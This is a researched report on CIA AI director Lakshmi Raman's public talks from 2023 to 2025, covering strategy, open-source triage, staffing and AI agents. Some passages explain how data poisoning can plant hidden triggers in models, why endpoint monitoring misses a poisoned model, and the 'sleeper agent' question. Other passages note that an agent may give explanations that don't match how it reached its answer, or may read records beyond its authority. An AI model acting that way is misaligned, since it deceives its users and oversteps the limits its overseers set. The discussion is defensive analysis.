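# Lakshmi Raman's Public Talks and Interviews on AI at the CIA since 2023

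## Lakshmi Raman's role and record of public appearances

Lakshmi Raman became head of artificial intelligence (AI) at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) around the end of 2021. She had joined the agency in 2002 as a software developer and risen through data science roles. From February 2023, she explained the CIA's work on AI to reporters, conference audiences and listeners of the agency's podcast. The CIA publishes little about its AI systems, so these appearances are among the few chances for outsiders to hear from a serving officer directly responsible for them.

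### Career and titles

Raman gave the fullest account of her career on *The Langley Files*, the CIA's public podcast. Her father had a doctorate in mathematics. Her mother worked in public health, then earned a master's in computer science and moved into telecoms. Raman studied biology at the University of Illinois, then earned a master's in computer science at the University of Chicago in 2002, according to *Lakshmi Raman Delivers Keynote for the POC's 5th Annual Artificial Intelligence Summit*, a profile on GovConExec, a trade site for government contractors. The CIA hired her that June.

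According to GovConExec, Raman was then a developer and team lead until the end of 2007, a manager after that, deputy chief of data science from January 2019, chief from April 2020, and director of AI from November 2021. It also lists her as a manager until December 2019, almost a year after she became deputy chief, so its dates may be rough. On the podcast, Raman described her last job before AI as running "enterprise data science", which made her responsible for all the agency's data scientists and their tools. Jennifer Ewbank, then the CIA's deputy director for digital innovation, chose her for the AI post. By the time of the podcast, Raman worked for Ewbank's successor, Juliane Gallina.

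Sources disagree about when the job began. Raman said on the podcast that her office "stood up in January 2021". GovCon Wire's *CIA's Lakshmi Raman* (2023), a report of a speech she gave that February, says the director's post was created in January 2022, two months after the date GovConExec gives for her appointment. The office may have existed before the post, or Raman may have misspoken and meant January 2022, which would bring all three dates close together. The AI director's first task was to write an AI strategy for the agency, which the CIA's director co-signed in July 2022.

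Sources give Raman four titles, which overlap too much to be four successive jobs. The oldest in the public record is "Director of AI", which GovCon Wire used in February 2023 and FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, still used in June 2024. A "Chief AI officer" is the official responsible for an agency's use and governance of AI. The CIA used that title on the podcast's episode page, *Spies Supercharged* (2024), dated 28 March 2024. *CIA Artificial Intelligence Chief Lakshmi Raman Talks Leveraging Tech* (Bennet, 2024) may have used it a few months earlier, since the article is dated May 2024 but its web address points to December 2023. Raman held both titles at once. On the podcast, the hosts introduced her as chief AI officer, and she called herself director of artificial intelligence. In June 2025, GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA Adds Fourth Pillar to AI Strategy, CAIO Says* combined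 the two as "CIA AI Director and Chief AI Officer".

CDO Magazine's *CIA Harnesses AI for Data Triage and Open Source Intelligence* (2 July 2024) gives Raman's title as "Director of AI innovation", as does *Lakshmi Raman*, an undated biography from the Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for government contractors. Vanderbilt University's *Summit Speakers*, for a summit in April 2025, calls her "Director, Office of Artificial Intelligence". Apart from the title, the Potomac and Vanderbilt biographies match almost word for word, which suggests that both hosts used the same official text and that someone updated the title between versions. It is unclear whether the change reflected a reorganised office or only a new name.

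### Terms that recur in the talks

A few terms recur in Raman's remarks. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and includes large language models, the systems behind chatbots. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, using software tools and databases. At the CIA, the term can be confused with the human agents the agency recruits. Open-source intelligence comes from publicly available material such as news reports, and is unrelated to open-source software.

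Triage means sorting a large volume of material so that analysts see the relevant part first. In an Aspen Institute collection (2024), Ewbank, the former digital chief, grouped it with translation and transcription as tasks for which the CIA uses AI to help analysts get through large amounts of information quickly. Enterprise use means applying AI to an agency's internal business, such as help desks and forms. Officials contrast it with "mission" use, meaning intelligence work itself, and it matters a good deal which one a speaker means.

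Other terms concern control and reliability. A human in the loop is a person who reviews or decides at a set point in an AI-assisted process. Explainability is how well users can learn why a system gave a particular output. Drift is a change or decline in a model's performance as real-world data becomes less like the data it was trained on. Data poisoning is planting malicious data in a training set to bias or damage the model's outputs.

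### What a serving officer can disclose

CIA officers sign a secrecy agreement when they join, and disclosing classified information without authority can be a crime. An officer speaking publicly can therefore share only what the agency has decided it can release. The podcast's hosts open by saying that secrecy is often vital and that the CIA will share "what we can when we can".

In practice, Raman has been able to outline the AI strategy, describe training programmes, name broad kinds of use and discuss risks in general terms. Some disclosures have been more specific. The Washington Times (2025) reported, in its account of her Vanderbilt talk, that the CIA had already put generative AI tools on its top secret systems. This shows where the technology runs, but not which models the agency uses there, what material it uses them on, or how often they make mistakes.

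The boundary is clearest in her answers to particular questions. One podcast host asked whether an analyst might someday use AI to detect a terrorist or counterintelligence threat that a human alone would miss. Raman replied that a human and AI together would outpace present practice, but gave no example. At a conference the following year she was enthusiastic about AI agents but, according to FedScoop's *The most exciting AI trend for the CIA?* (2025), "stopped short of connecting it to mission applications". Neither answer shows that the CIA lacks such uses. Her colleague Nand Mulchandani, the agency's first chief technology officer, worked under the same constraint. Bajak (2024), who interviewed him for the Associated Press, reported that the CIA's other language-model projects were secret.

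An unclassified talk is decent evidence that the agency acknowledges a kind of AI use, but weak evidence of the scale or success of that use. Silence on a topic is hardly evidence of anything. Classification restricts the technology itself as well as what officials can say about it. FedScoop's award profile, *Lakshmi Raman*, mentions the limits classification places on the agency's work with commercial AI products.

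The CIA uses public appearances partly to attract recruits and technology suppliers. Gallina said on the podcast that she hoped outreach would bring in companies with new technology, and that talk of ethics would win over people who had been "apprehensive in the past" about building things for the CIA. The episode page links to the agency's job listings and its portal for technology suppliers. John Ratcliffe (2026), the CIA's director, gave a similar reason in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*. He said that he seldom speaks in public and was doing so because of his audience's part in American innovation. These aims give speakers a reason to dwell on what is going well, though they don't make the remarks untrue.

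### The confirmed appearances

Dated sources confirm eleven appearances between February 2023 and September 2025, though a few of the dates have to be inferred. Fox Business' *CIA official says China 'growing every which way' on artificial intelligence* places Raman at Politico's AI & Tech Summit, which took place in September 2023. An interview listed on Federal News Network's *Lakshmi Raman* page appears to date from December 2023, judging by the web address of Bennet's report. The CIA released its podcast episode on 28 March 2024, but the conversation probably took place early in 2024, because Raman spoke of an executive order signed "three months ago" and President Biden had signed that order at the end of October 2023.

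The best evidence for the date of TechCrunch's interview, *CIA AI director Lakshmi Raman* (2024), part of a series on women in AI, is a BTW Media article about it published on 22 July 2024. The Washington Times reported on Monday 14 April 2025 that the Vanderbilt talk had taken place the previous Friday. Vanderbilt University (2025) published its own account in May. GovCIO, a media company that covers federal technology, said only that its June 2025 workshop fell on a Tuesday, but GovEvents' *AI Building Blocks Workshop* (2025) gives the date. GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Building Blocks* names the moderator, and its *2025 AI Building Blocks Recap* (2025) offers a recording.

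Two more sources complete the list for 2025. GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA's Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says* is a second report on the June panel where Raman discussed AI agents. DefenseScoop's *Transparency is key as AI gets smarter, experts say* (2025) covers a September panel on trust in advanced AI. The table also includes GovCon Wire's *CIA's Top AI Official Previews Remarks Ahead of AI Summit*, a short exchange from early 2024. In the table's third column, a fireside chat is an onstage conversation with a host, and AWS is Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business.

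| Date | Event or outlet | Format | Host or questioner | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2023 | 4th Annual AI Summit, McLean, Virginia | Keynote speech | Potomac Officers Club (host) | Press report (GovCon Wire) |
| September 2023 | AI & Tech Summit | Conference session | Politico (host) | Press report (Fox Business) |
| December 2023 (probable) | Federal News Network | Interview | Federal News Network | Outlet's article (Federal News Network); second report (Bennet) |
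| Early 2024, before 21 March | GovCon Wire | Short interview | GovCon Wire | Outlet's article (GovCon Wire) |
| 28 March 2024 (release) | *The Langley Files* | Podcast, with Juliane Gallina | CIA hosts "Dee" and "Walter" | 42-minute recording and transcript (CIA) |
| June 2024 (reported 27 June) | AWS event | Keynote interview on stage | AWS (host) | Press report (FedScoop) |
| July 2024 (by the 22nd) | TechCrunch | Interview | TechCrunch | Outlet's article (TechCrunch) |
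| 11 April 2025 | Vanderbilt University summit | Keynote and fireside chat | Padma Raghavan, Vanderbilt's chief research officer | Host's report (Vanderbilt University); press report (The Washington Times) |
| 10 June 2025 | AWS Public Sector Summit, Washington | Panel with Stephen Schmidt of AWS | AWS (host) | Press reports (FedScoop, GovCIO Media & Research) |
| 17 June 2025 | AI Building Blocks Workshop, Washington | Fireside chat | Amy Kluber, GovCIO's editor-in-chief | Recording (GovCIO Media & Research); host's report (GovCIO Media & Research) |
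| 12 September 2025 | Billington Cybersecurity Summit, Washington | Panel | Sean Batir of AWS | Press report (DefenseScoop) |

As the last column shows, only the podcast has a transcript, and only the podcast and the GovCIO session have recordings. In both cases, the organisation asking the questions had invited Raman to its own programme. For most of the other appearances, readers depend on the sentences that a reporter or host chose to keep. AWS, which sells cloud services to the CIA, appears more often than any other organisation, as host of two sessions and employer of the moderator at a third.

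The Potomac Officers Club billed Raman as closing keynote speaker at its next AI summit, on 21 March 2024, but no report from the day has surfaced, so it is unclear whether she gave the speech. GovConExec's headline describes her as delivering it, but the article is an announcement, and GovCon Wire's interview was a preview with a link for tickets. FedScoop's award profile mentions an undated interview "earlier this year", which could be the AWS session of June 2024 rather than a separate appearance.

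No dated source shows that Raman appeared at the AI+ Expo, a Washington technology fair that Events DC's *SCSP AI+ Expo* (2025) lists for 2–4 June 2025. There is also no dated source confirming that she gave an interview to Bloomberg or to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

The record of Raman's public appearances ends with the Billington panel. More senior officials spoke for the CIA at the following year's editions of two of these events: Ratcliffe at the AWS summit on 30 June 2026 and, as MeriTalk reported, Deputy Director Michael Ellis at Billington on 8 September. Their appearances are not evidence that Raman had left. The CIA's *News and Stories* page shows no announcement about the AI post between September 2025 and February 2026, but the agency may not announce changes at that level. The post may also have moved or changed its name, since *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing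 to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) describes how the CIA reorganised and renamed its digital directorate in 2026. It is therefore unknown whether Raman still led the agency's AI work in late 2026. The last date on which a source shows her in the post is 12 September 2025.

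## Interviews with news outlets and the CIA's own podcast

Raman's main example in her interviews with Federal News Network and the CIA's podcast was the agency's use of large language models on open-source material. She explained more about what can go wrong with such models in the Federal News Network interview.

### Foreign threats and an internal chatbot

At Politico's AI & Tech Summit on 27 September 2023, Raman said adversaries could use AI for deepfakes (fake video, images or audio that seem real), disinformation and cyberattacks, and that it would bring these threats at a new scale and speed. Governments forged evidence and broke into networks long before generative AI existed, but the work now takes fewer people, which is mostly what has changed. A few operators with a language model can write thousands of different false posts, or a separate deceptive email for each target, which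 used to take a large staff. Raman also discussed China's AI programme, which she described as "growing every which way", according to a Fox Business headline.

Raman also said that the CIA was developing an internal chatbot and that demand for its AI specialists exceeded the supply.

At about the same time, Bloomberg reported that the CIA planned a ChatGPT-style tool to sort through large amounts of public data quickly. According to a summary of the report by the news site The Blaze, the agency's Open-Source Enterprise division would produce the tool. The CIA and 17 other US intelligence agencies would have access to it, but lawmakers and the public would not. Bloomberg's named source was Randy Nixon, the division's director, not Raman. Nixon's tool may be the chatbot she mentioned, though neither official has said so on the record. By May 2024, Bajak reported, thousands of analysts were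 using a tool of this kind for open-source work. CDO Magazine's item on the tool credited Raman with calling AI the CIA's biggest threat and biggest resource, which was Politico's headline.

### Language models for open-source material

Raman gave a fuller account of this kind of work to Tom Temin, host of *Federal Drive* on Federal News Network. The interview probably took place in December 2023, based on two summaries of it. Bennet's summary advertises registration for a March 2024 conference, and Potomac Officers Club's *CIA to Integrate Generative AI to Help Humans, Chief AI Officer Says* includes remarks by other officials from "October" and "November" alongside hers.

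Raman told Temin that generative AI "caught the intelligence community by storm" in late 2022. CIA officers had always struggled to find what was relevant in everything the agency collects, and she said language models had brought "really significant progress" with open-source material. Officers used them to cluster, search and summarise events.

Clustering groups reports of the same event, so two hundred articles about one explosion appear as a single item. Officers can search for events by subject, read a summary of each cluster's main points, and open the original reports when something looks important. Raman said that, as a result, important information became easier to identify and officers could "delve deeper when needed".

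The software saves time by letting officers skip reading some reports in full, which also creates a risk. If it puts a report of a second explosion into the cluster for the first, the summary may describe a single explosion, and an officer who reads only the summary has no reason to suspect another. A human in the loop will find it much harder to notice such an omission than to correct a false sentence.

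Federal News Network opened its article with a forecast, in the outlet's own words, that chatbots would not replace the CIA's analysts "any time soon". Raman's reported position was that the CIA wanted AI to augment its analysts, an intention that doesn't depend on how good the models become.

### Data poisoning, output monitoring and drift

Raman named data poisoning as one of the CIA's biggest concerns about adopting AI. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can therefore plant pages that developers may later collect as training data. A model trained on those pages may develop a general bias, such as a habit of describing one government's actions favourably. It may also develop a hidden trigger, behaving normally until a particular phrase appears in a request. Ordinary tests can easily miss a trigger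 because the testers don't know which phrase to try.

The CIA has particular reason to worry, since its opponents include governments with the money and patience for such an attack. It also can't inspect all the data an outside company used to train a model. Raman mentioned supply chain risk management as one of the agency's priorities, which here means checking where models, data and software come from.

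Poisoning differs from ordinary disinformation, although the two can look alike to an analyst. A false news story can mislead a sound model that summarises it, even if the story was never in the training data. Checking the model's origins doesn't prevent this, so the analyst still has to judge whether the story is true.

Raman said the CIA was reducing the risk of poisoning by monitoring more than the usual "endpoints" of an application programming interface (API) and concentrating on what its models produce. An API is the channel through which one program sends requests to another, and an endpoint is an address on that channel. Security staff commonly watch endpoints to see who is connecting, how often, and whether they have permission. This can expose an intruder but not a poisoned model, because authorised officers send it proper requests through the proper channel and only the content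 of its replies is wrong.

Output monitoring means examining those replies, for example by periodically asking the model questions with known answers or looking for sudden changes in how it treats a subject. Raman did not say which methods the CIA uses, or whether people or software do the checking. Bennet went further than the original article, writing that the agency had tools for "monitoring and preventing" data poisoning. Monitoring outputs can reveal damage after training, but it doesn't keep malicious data out of the training set.

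AI models can drift even when no one attacks them. Raman contrasted them with most other software, which is deterministic, so the same input gives the same output and a fault tends to recur until someone fixes it. The models the CIA uses are more probabilistic. They produce likely answers, and those answers can get worse without any error message.

She described model drift as a function of data drift over time. Suppose an armed group in a civil war splits in two. A model that learned to sort reports about the war before the split may keep filing the new group's attacks under the old name.

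A single test before the CIA adopts a model can't detect drift, so Raman said the agency had to build checks for it into its AI governance plan and evaluate its models continuously. She also said that officers who use the models need training to recognise when the quality of the outputs is changing. She returned to drift at conferences in 2025, when the subject was AI agents.

Her account of these risks is sound and more technical than most of her other remarks from this period, but it describes only what the CIA was trying to do. She gave no example of a poisoned data set the agency had found or a model it had withdrawn because of drift.

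### Training and the shortage of specialists

Raman told Federal News Network that the CIA's "talent bottleneck" was a "huge challenge". She said the agency's data scientists, methodologists and business analysts were "really top of the line", but demand for their services exceeded supply. She had made the same point at Politico's summit a few months earlier.

One response was to train existing staff. Raman wanted everyone from the general workforce to senior leaders to be trained in AI, so that they would understand how it could help in their jobs. She also said that "tradecraft", the CIA's word for its officers' working methods, would have to include tools that were new to some officers and changing for others. Such training makes more people competent users, but it does less to relieve the shortage of specialists who can build a model or work out why its results have declined.

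The CIA was also extending its partnerships with universities, national laboratories and other intelligence agencies. Raman gave the example of an AI model exchange through which the intelligence agencies share capabilities, and said it encouraged trust and transparency between them. Sharing also saves scarce labour if one agency can use what another has already built. But a flaw in a shared model can spread to every agency that adopts it, and a model that works well on one agency's data may do badly on another's, so each agency still needs some specialists of its own to test the models it receives.

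### Strategy and values on the CIA's podcast

In an episode of *The Langley Files* released on 28 March 2024, Raman described the three pillars of the CIA's AI strategy at the time. One was AI as an intelligence topic, with officers collecting and analysing information about adversaries' plans for AI and their use of it. Another was AI as a "mission enabler", meaning the CIA's use of AI in its own work. The last was governance and evaluation, which she described as a process for overseeing the adoption of AI tools and keeping the agency accountable.

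Much of the guidance for that last pillar came from the White House. Raman cited President Biden's October 2023 executive order, a follow-up memo from the Office of Management and Budget, and a then-forthcoming memorandum on AI in national security. Biden issued the national security memorandum in October 2024, but President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, so her account describes earlier rules.

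When the hosts asked about risks, Raman began with outside threats, as she had at Politico's summit. She said adversaries would use convincing fake news, video and audio to manipulate public opinion. Hackers, she said, were already using AI to improve phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files, and were adapting language models to write malware. She added that the same models could help defenders, for example by finding the patterns of an attack in large amounts of data.

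Asked later about intelligence work in particular, Raman agreed that using AI at the CIA carried risks and said that its governance covered data security, ethics, law and "technical guardrails". She did not explain any of these, and neither data poisoning nor drift came up.

Raman said the CIA was "already incorporating" language models into its open-source mission and that they were giving officers "deep insights" into a very large body of data. She described further uses as possibilities rather than deployed systems, saying the agency was "continuing to think about" how generative AI could help officers with search, new ideas and critical thinking.

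One host, Dee, asked about the legal implications of AI and whether privacy protections put the United States at a disadvantage against countries with fewer restrictions. Raman answered that democratic values and attention to ethics, privacy and civil liberties were an advantage, and called this a "superpower". She argued, partly on practical grounds, that a model trained without bias is more likely to work as intended. She also pointed to the variety of American companies and research institutions, and to heavy private investment. These are reasonable points, but a government that collects data on its citizens without legal limits may still have more material to train on, and Raman did not say whether the CIA's restrictions had held back its own work.

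Juliane Gallina, the CIA's digital chief, made several of the episode's other points about AI. The CIA's episode page opens with an unattributed quotation about adversaries' investment and the need to "master this technology", which the CIA's transcript attributes to Gallina. She also raised a problem that applies directly to the summaries Raman had described to Federal News Network. CIA analysts have to show the sources behind their conclusions, but the new text that generative models write can be hard to trace to its sources. Gallina wanted AI tools to meet the same standard as analysts.

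Both women argued for "human-machine teaming", and Gallina supported it with chess, saying that a human with an AI beats either one playing alone. Mixed teams did win some tournaments in the 2000s, but chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little. The example is therefore a poor guide to how long such teams keep their lead. A better argument for human analysts is that their work has no fixed rules and often no clear result to learn from.

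The two interviews also give different impressions of staffing. Raman told an outside interviewer that a lack of staff was holding back the agency's AI work. On the podcast, she praised the CIA's specialists without mentioning a shortage, and Gallina said that her directorate found it "fairly easy" to bring in experienced people. Raman's and Gallina's statements can both be true, because Gallina was comparing her directorate with other parts of the CIA and was not speaking only of AI specialists.

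These differences probably reflect the audience as well as the interviewer's independence. Temin's interview was part of a series about AI systems, aimed at people who work in or with the federal government, while the podcast is for the general public and helps the CIA recruit. Federal News Network's article omits Temin's questions, so readers cannot tell whether he pressed Raman about drift or she raised it herself. The podcast transcript includes the questions, so readers can see that her answer on legal limits was incomplete.

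### Commercial products and purpose-built tools

An episode of FedScoop's *Daily Scoop* podcast features an interview with Raman. Its written introduction, *An interview with the CIA's head of AI*, lists the topics as promising uses of AI, effects on the workforce and governance in a highly classified setting. The introduction has no date, but its reference to the 2023 executive order and FedScoop's other coverage of Raman suggest 2024. The episode may have drawn on her onstage interview at the AWS event in June 2024.

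According to FedScoop, classification places "inevitable limitations" on the CIA's work with commercial AI products. An ordinary chatbot, for example, runs on the supplier's computers, so an officer who pasted in a classified report would be sending it over the internet, outside the government's protected systems. Questions about public material can also be sensitive, because a series of searches about one foreign official may reveal whom the CIA is interested in.

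An agency can get around this by having the supplier install the product inside a classified network. That requires security approval and, usually, engineers with clearances. Updates may arrive late because the network is separate from the internet, and the supplier can't find and fix faults by watching how people use the product.

A purpose-built tool gives the agency more control over which data to search, who sees the results and how each summary links to its sources, which would help with the problem Gallina described. But building and maintaining it takes the specialists who Raman said were in short supply, and the agency may fall behind commercial products that improve every few months.

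The two approaches overlap, since developers can build their own search and security functions around a model they have bought. The CIA would then control what goes into the tool and who uses it, but would still depend on the supplier to train the model, so the risk of data poisoning would remain.

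## Talks at industry and university conferences

Between 2023 and 2025, Raman's conference talks shifted from software that helps CIA officers read to software that can act on their behalf. She usually spoke to government officials and the companies that sell to them. Amazon, which sells cloud services to the CIA, hosted two of the best-documented sessions.

### Governance and access in the earlier talks

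At the Potomac Officers Club's summit in February 2023, Raman explained why the CIA had put one person in charge of AI. According to GovCon Wire, she said that deploying AI on a large scale took "the ability to influence culture, technologies and processes". GovCon Wire reported a year later that she had also said new systems had to respect individual rights and use lawfully obtained data, and that human judgment and accountability were critical.

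Raman spoke at the club's next summit, in March 2024. GovCon Wire's *How the CIA Is Democratizing AI Access* quotes her as saying she could not "stress enough" the importance of getting governance right, which then meant following President Biden's executive order.

On 12 June 2024 she spoke at AI FedLab, a GovCIO event in Reston, Virginia. That talk and the March speech bring her confirmed appearances to thirteen. GovCIO Media & Research's *5 Takeaways from AI FedLab* quotes her as saying that the first thing to ask is "is AI the right solution for this problem?" Sometimes it isn't, as when an officer wants every report that names a particular ship. An ordinary text search is enough for that and gives the same result each time. A language model becomes useful when some of the reports describe the ship without naming it.

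### Triage and drafting at the 2024 AWS Summit

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Raman was the first of three guests in the hour-long keynote at the AWS Summit in Washington. Dave Levy, the AWS vice president in charge of sales to governments and other public bodies, interviewed her on stage. According to MeriTalk, she said informing policymakers meant going through vast amounts of data, so triage was "a huge part of what we have to do". AI helped with translation, transcription and other processing that lets analysts filter incoming data.

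Software often does these tasks in sequence, such as transcribing a recorded phone call, translating the text into English and then ranking it by likely importance. An early error carries through to the later steps. If the transcription gets a surname wrong, the translation will repeat the mistake, and an analyst who searches for the name won't find the call.

Raman also described the CIA's open-source work, where officers were "neck deep" in news stories arriving every minute from around the world. Generative AI helped them search, write and brainstorm. She said the agency needed "foundational capabilities" to support these tools, for deploying and cataloguing models and working on training data.

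The main risk she discussed was that officers might use the technology unsafely. They had to know that AI had produced an output and be able to check it for accuracy. She said she worked with the CIA's lawyers and its privacy and civil liberties office on issues such as bias.

The duty to check AI output is harder to meet for some tasks than for others. An analyst can compare a summary with the original report in a few minutes. But an analyst who can't read Persian can't check a translation from Persian, and the software is meant to save the time of officers who can. The CIA saves little time if those officers check every line, but if they check only a sample, some errors will get through, and the agency has to decide how many it can accept and on which subjects. Raman doesn't discuss that choice in her reported remarks.

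She repeated that AI was meant to augment the CIA's analysts, and GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA, Army Tech Leaders Cite Speed, Safety in AI Priorities* reported that she didn't think it would ever replace them.

Levy's company, AWS, had products to sell to the CIA. In the same keynote, it announced that US intelligence agencies could now get two of Anthropic's Claude models through its marketplace (AWS, 2024). At the 2025 summit, it launched Secret-West, a new group of data centres for classified work. In 2026, Amazon offered intelligence agencies $1 billion in credits to speed their move to its cloud, and the CIA plans to use them, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026). Nothing suggests that AWS shaped Raman's answers, but a supplier interviewing a customer at its own event has little reason to ask which purchases were disappointing.

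### "Strategic necessity" at Vanderbilt

On 11 April 2025, Raman gave a keynote at Vanderbilt University's Summit on Modern Conflict and Emerging Threats, then took questions from Padma Raghavan, the university's chief research officer. Raman called AI "a strategic necessity" because adversaries were moving quickly to exploit it.

Her main example was China. She said that Chinese models had "closed the quality gap" and that China led in AI publications and patents, citing the 2025 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of data on the field. The point about models is the stronger evidence, because counts of papers and patents measure activity more than quality. None of these figures measures how well a country's intelligence services use the technology.

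Raman said her office had created a central platform for deploying models and a searchable repository of tools and datasets, and had helped to set up an internal AI Learning Center, Vanderbilt University reported. Ten months earlier, at Levy's event, she had said the CIA needed such foundations. She also said the CIA was "not a research organization", so it relied on universities and laboratories for some applied research.

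She also said that analysts used generative AI on the CIA's top secret systems for summaries, search and ideas, and to produce "counter-assumptions to their arguments", according to The Washington Times (2025). For example, an analyst might conclude that a government is massing troops on a border only to win concessions in talks, which assumes that its leaders still expect the talks to succeed. A model could generate the counter-assumption that they have already given up on the talks, and the analyst could then look for evidence either way.

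An error does less harm here than in a summary, where an omission may go unnoticed. The analyst tests each suggestion, so a bad one wastes only a few minutes. However, a model trained on published writing will tend to produce alternatives that other people have already thought of, and an analyst who has dismissed five familiar objections may feel too confident in a conclusion.

Raman imagined future AI assistants that would help analysts get through "massive amounts of reporting from thousands of sources", including text, images and sound. She said it was unclear when artificial general intelligence (AI that would match or surpass people in most kinds of intellectual work) would arrive or how it would affect national security.

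Raghavan pressed her on this, asking whether an advanced AI could behave like a "sleeper agent", a spy who lives quietly in a country until called on. "We don't know," Raman replied. "That's why it's a known unknown." Data poisoning can produce something similar by planting hidden triggers in a model. This is one of the few times in these talks that Raman admitted ignorance in response to a host's follow-up question.

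### AI agents and the form-filling example

Raman returned to the AWS Summit on 10 June 2025 for a discussion with Steve Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer. Danielle Ruderman, an AWS manager, moderated. Asked which AI trend most excited her, Raman chose AI agents, specifically their enterprise use. She said they could help with the CIA's help desk and fill out forms so that an officer only had to check the result and "hit submit".

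A claim for travel expenses shows how an agent could fill in a form, although reports of the session mention no particular one. An officer returning from a conference asks the agent to prepare the claim. The agent looks up the dates in a travel database, the officer's department in a personnel database, and the daily allowance in a table of rates. Raman called this "tool calling": a model sends requests to other programs and uses what they return. The agent then fills in the fields, and the officer reads the form, corrects it if necessary and submits it. In Raman's description, a person is "always" at "the crucial step to review what's going on".

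She told the audience that agents raised concerns, including drift, even in this lower-stakes work, FedScoop reported. If the CIA starts charging conference fees to its training budget instead of its travel budget, for example, an agent that learned from older claims may keep charging them to travel. The officer could correct this, but many officers will use the agent because they don't know the rules. Several hundred people may each approve one normal-looking form with the same error, and nobody will see the pattern unless someone examines the claims together.

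Raman was also concerned about explainability. She said an agent was "probably a little bit of a bigger black box" and asked whether the CIA could explain to its users what went on inside. If the agent enters an allowance $200 lower than the officer expected, the figure may still be right, perhaps because the conference provided meals. If the agent shows which record and rule it used, the officer can check the figure quickly. Otherwise, the officer has to redo the calculation or trust the number. Asking the agent for its reasons may not help much, since a language model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it reached the answer, so a log of the records it opened is better evidence.

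The officer's review of the form can't prevent an AI agent from reading records it isn't legally allowed to use. To explain a gap in the travel dates, the agent might open the officer's medical leave records, which the agency may hold under stricter rules. The officer sees the form only after the agent has read those records, and the form may contain no errors. Raman said that drawing on several databases required extra checks that the CIA was allowed to do so. Those checks have to happen before the agent retrieves anything.

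In AWS's *AI security strategies from Amazon and the CIA* (2025), Schmidt said that agents should act only within the context of the person asking, and that their owners must be able to prove to regulators what the software did. These rules would keep an agent out of files its user can't open, although they would not stop it from combining two databases that the user may consult separately but may not lawfully merge.

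Schmidt also said that someone can ask a model the same question 100 times and not get the same answer every time, a remark that GovCIO Media & Research credited to Raman. For the expense claim, two officers with identical trips could receive different forms. An agent that handles a case correctly once may fail on the next attempt, so testers have to run the same case many times and count the failures. One failure in a hundred may be acceptable when an officer reads each form before submitting it, but much less so when the software acts by itself. Schmidt said that actions needed closer scrutiny than answers.

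Raman's example from cybersecurity is closer to that line. Analysts used to search network data by hand for suspicious connections to block. AI can now do the sorting, she said, and "let the security analysts make the decision". But an attack may move faster than an analyst can read, which will create pressure to let the software block connections too. She also wanted AI to speed up accreditation, the security approval a system needs before the CIA can use it.

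Raman said the agency had seen "measurable increases in productivity" from AI, but the reports of the session contain no measurement. At the same summit, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, said one person could now get through 10,000 hours of media content in an hour, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *5 Takeaways from AWS Summit 2025* (2025). That figure describes only speed, not how much important material the software missed, which would be more useful to know about either claim.

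### A fourth pillar for the AI strategy

On 17 June 2025, a week after the AWS session, Raman announced an addition to the CIA's AI strategy at GovCIO's AI Building Blocks Workshop in Washington. Amy Kluber, GovCIO's editor-in-chief, interviewed her there about the role of chief AI officer. Microsoft sponsored the workshop, and GovEvents lists tickets at $10 for government staff and $844.94 for people from industry.

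The new pillar ties AI directly to the CIA's core missions. Raman had described only three pillars at Vanderbilt in April, and the two published accounts of them differ slightly.

| Pillar | April 2025, as reported by Vanderbilt University | June 2025, as reported by GovCIO Media & Research |
|---|---|---|
| First | AI as an intelligence topic | Understanding adversaries' AI capabilities |
| Second | AI as a mission enabler | Improving internal operations through AI |
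| Third | AI as a capability that needs strong governance | Responsible stewardship through standards, testing and fiscal oversight |
| Fourth | None reported | Direct support for analysis, intelligence collection, covert action and counterintelligence |

The accounts match on studying adversaries, and differ on governance only in that the June version adds control of spending. The difference over the second pillar matters more because it determines how new the fourth one is. If "internal operations" means enterprise use, the CIA's written strategy had previously left out intelligence work itself, so the fourth pillar filled a large gap. If the second pillar already covered AI as a "mission enabler", the fourth made an existing aim more explicit and perhaps gave it more weight.

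The evidence favours the latter reading. On the CIA's podcast in 2024, Raman had called the agency's use of AI in its own work a "mission enabler", and at Vanderbilt she described analysts using generative AI on top secret systems. Analysis is one of the core missions named in the fourth pillar, so AI was already supporting at least one of them before she announced the pillar. GovCIO Media & Research's *5 Takeaways from AI Building Blocks* (2025) presents the pillar as a shift away from "understanding and internal use", which probably overstates the change.

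Raman explained the change mainly in terms of access. The CIA had been "democratizing" AI so that its data scientists and developers could easily use it. Now it was moving to "commoditization", so that AI would be "available all the time" and officers could build it into their daily work. Raman seems to have meant something like electricity, which people use without asking a specialist to connect it each time, rather than the usual business sense of a product so standard that buyers choose on price.

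As more people get access to AI, more of them will face the form-filling problems. An officer who uses a model as routinely as email may not know that it can drift, which a data scientist probably would. In the reported remarks, Raman also gives no example of AI in covert action, where a mistake could do far more damage than a wrong expense claim and the CIA is least likely to discuss it.

Raman argued that an agency without a chief AI officer risked fragmented adoption, weaker compliance and duplicated work. That is plausible, because separate offices would otherwise each build things like the shared platform and repository she described at Vanderbilt. She also said the CIA led the intelligence community, and the government "writ large", in its approach to AI. Outsiders cannot check that claim because most of the work she was comparing is secret.

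### Who decides and who bears the risk

On 12 September 2025, Raman joined a panel on advanced AI, moderated by Sean Batir of AWS, at the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in Washington. In the one remark DefenseScoop quotes from her, she said that AI could be "an intelligence amplifier with the human during the process", with the person "keeping their eyes on everything that's happening" and able to help at the end. Speakers from companies including Anthropic and Microsoft, and from the Pentagon's research agency, made the other reported comments, which covered malicious prompts, transparent systems and automatic software repair.

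Monitoring everything is a stricter standard than the one Raman had set in June, when a person reviewed the agent's work at a crucial step. It also becomes harder to meet as the software does more. An officer can follow an agent that consults three databases, but not an assistant that reads thousands of sources overnight. In that case the officer sees only what the software selects, so human review depends on the quality of the selection.

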